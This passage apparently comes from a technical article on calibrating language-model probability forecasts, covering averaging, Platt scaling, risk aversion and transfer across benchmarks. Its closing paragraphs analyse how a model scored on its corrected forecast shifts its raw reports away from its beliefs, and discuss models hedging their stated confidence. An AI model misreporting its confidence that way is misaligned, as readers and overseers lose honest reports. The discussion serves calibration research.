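where n is the number of forecasts and d is the slope. Alur and colleagues prove that this is Platt scaling applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. They preferred ordinary Platt scaling because they could apply it after the supervisor had revised the forecast.

### What could make the forecasts cautious

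Averaging can make a combined forecast too cautious even if every forecast is honest and well calibrated. Suppose two agents start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1. Both report 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Multiplying the log odds of the average by 2 (a slope of 2) gives exactly those odds.

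Missing information alone does not make forecasts underconfident. A forecaster that knows little should give a probability close to the usual frequency of such events. That forecast can still be perfectly calibrated, in which case pushing it toward 0% or 100% would make it worse. An event that looks 85% likely to a well-informed reader may deserve 60% on the evidence the model found, so this gap does not show that the model was hedging.

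Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to forecast cautiously, but they did not test this. The evidence from question answering points the other way, since Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence and that preference training increased overconfidence. People may prefer confident answers but still want forecasts to be cautious. A direct test would have to compare forecasts from the same model before and after preference training.

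A response to scoring could produce the same pattern. Under the log score, a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion divides its log odds by 1 + Cα, so if Cα = 0.73, multiplying the reported log odds by √3 recovers its beliefs exactly. This explanation is unlikely for a model that has only been prompted, because most models react little to a stated score. Researchers could check by asking for the same forecasts under different stated scores.

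Several of these explanations lead to the same slope, so the curve from forecasts to frequencies cannot show which is right. A comparison with people is more informative. Alur and colleagues found that the best slope was 1.72 for superforecasters and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Superforecasters were not trained the way language models are, so a slope of about 1.7 needs no explanation specific to AI. The difference between the two slopes might come from a learned habit, but it could also be due to chance, because both were fitted to a single set of questions.

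The forecasts of 95% for certain outcomes are the best evidence of a learned habit, because if the model knew the outcome, neither averaging nor missing information explains them. But these cases contribute very little to the improvement in the score. Researchers could find out how much of the remaining caution comes from averaging by fitting one slope to single forecasts and another to averages of the same forecasts.

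### Where a correction breaks down

A correction based on outcomes needs many resolved questions. Among 25 forecasts of 70%, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That error is too large to distinguish a forecaster that needs no correction, whose expected share is 70%, from one that needs a slope of √3, whose expected share is 81%. Old questions are a poor substitute for new ones because the model may have seen the answers in training, which would make it appear better informed than it is about the future.

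A correction fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. In Alur and colleagues' test, Platt scaling gave only about half as much improvement when fitted on a different benchmark as when fitted on the same one, and isotonic regression lost most of its benefit. Moon's method for converting language models' judgements into probabilities also worked less well when its examples came from a different set of questions.

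Different models can also need corrections in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues' forecasting models, trained using GRPO with division by the standard deviation, were overconfident. If such a model gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, a slope of √3 raises the forecast to 98% and triples the loss from miscalibration. Fitting the slope to each model avoids assuming in advance that it is overconfident or underconfident. Kumaran and colleagues in effect did this by dividing a model's raw outputs by a fitted constant, which for two options is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of one over the constant.

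Correcting each yes/no question separately can also make a set of forecasts inconsistent. If three candidates are equally likely to win and a model gives each a 33% chance, a correction with a slope of √3 lowers each forecast to 23%, so the total falls to 69%. Many of Prophet Arena's events have several mutually exclusive outcomes, so a developer would have to rescale the corrected probabilities to sum to 100%.

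Even when this kind of correction succeeds, it does not show what the model believes. If events happen 70% of the time when a model reports 60%, the model may believe 70% and hedge, or it may believe 60% and report it honestly. The corrected forecast is 70% in both cases. The dice method could help tell the two cases apart if researchers asked the model about known chances in the same way as about real events. But a model might report a chance it could calculate and still hedge about real events, as the ambiguity-averse reporter did with share prices.

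A system that learns from the score of its corrected report can also cancel the correction. For example, the risk-averse reporter with Cα = 0.73 under the log score reports 69% when it believes an event is 80% likely, and a correction with a slope of √3 turns this back into 80%. If the developer then starts to score the corrected forecast, the reporter still prefers the scores for a forecast of 69%, so it reports 61%, which the correction turns into 69%.

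Offerman and colleagues avoided this by basing payment on the original report and correcting it only in the analysis. A developer can do the same by keeping the correction out of the training reward. Including the correction is less harmful for a learner that maximises its expected score. If the learner believes 70%, it learns to report 62%, which the correction turns back into 70%. But its original reports are then no longer honest, and anyone who reads them uncorrected will think the model is less confident than it is.
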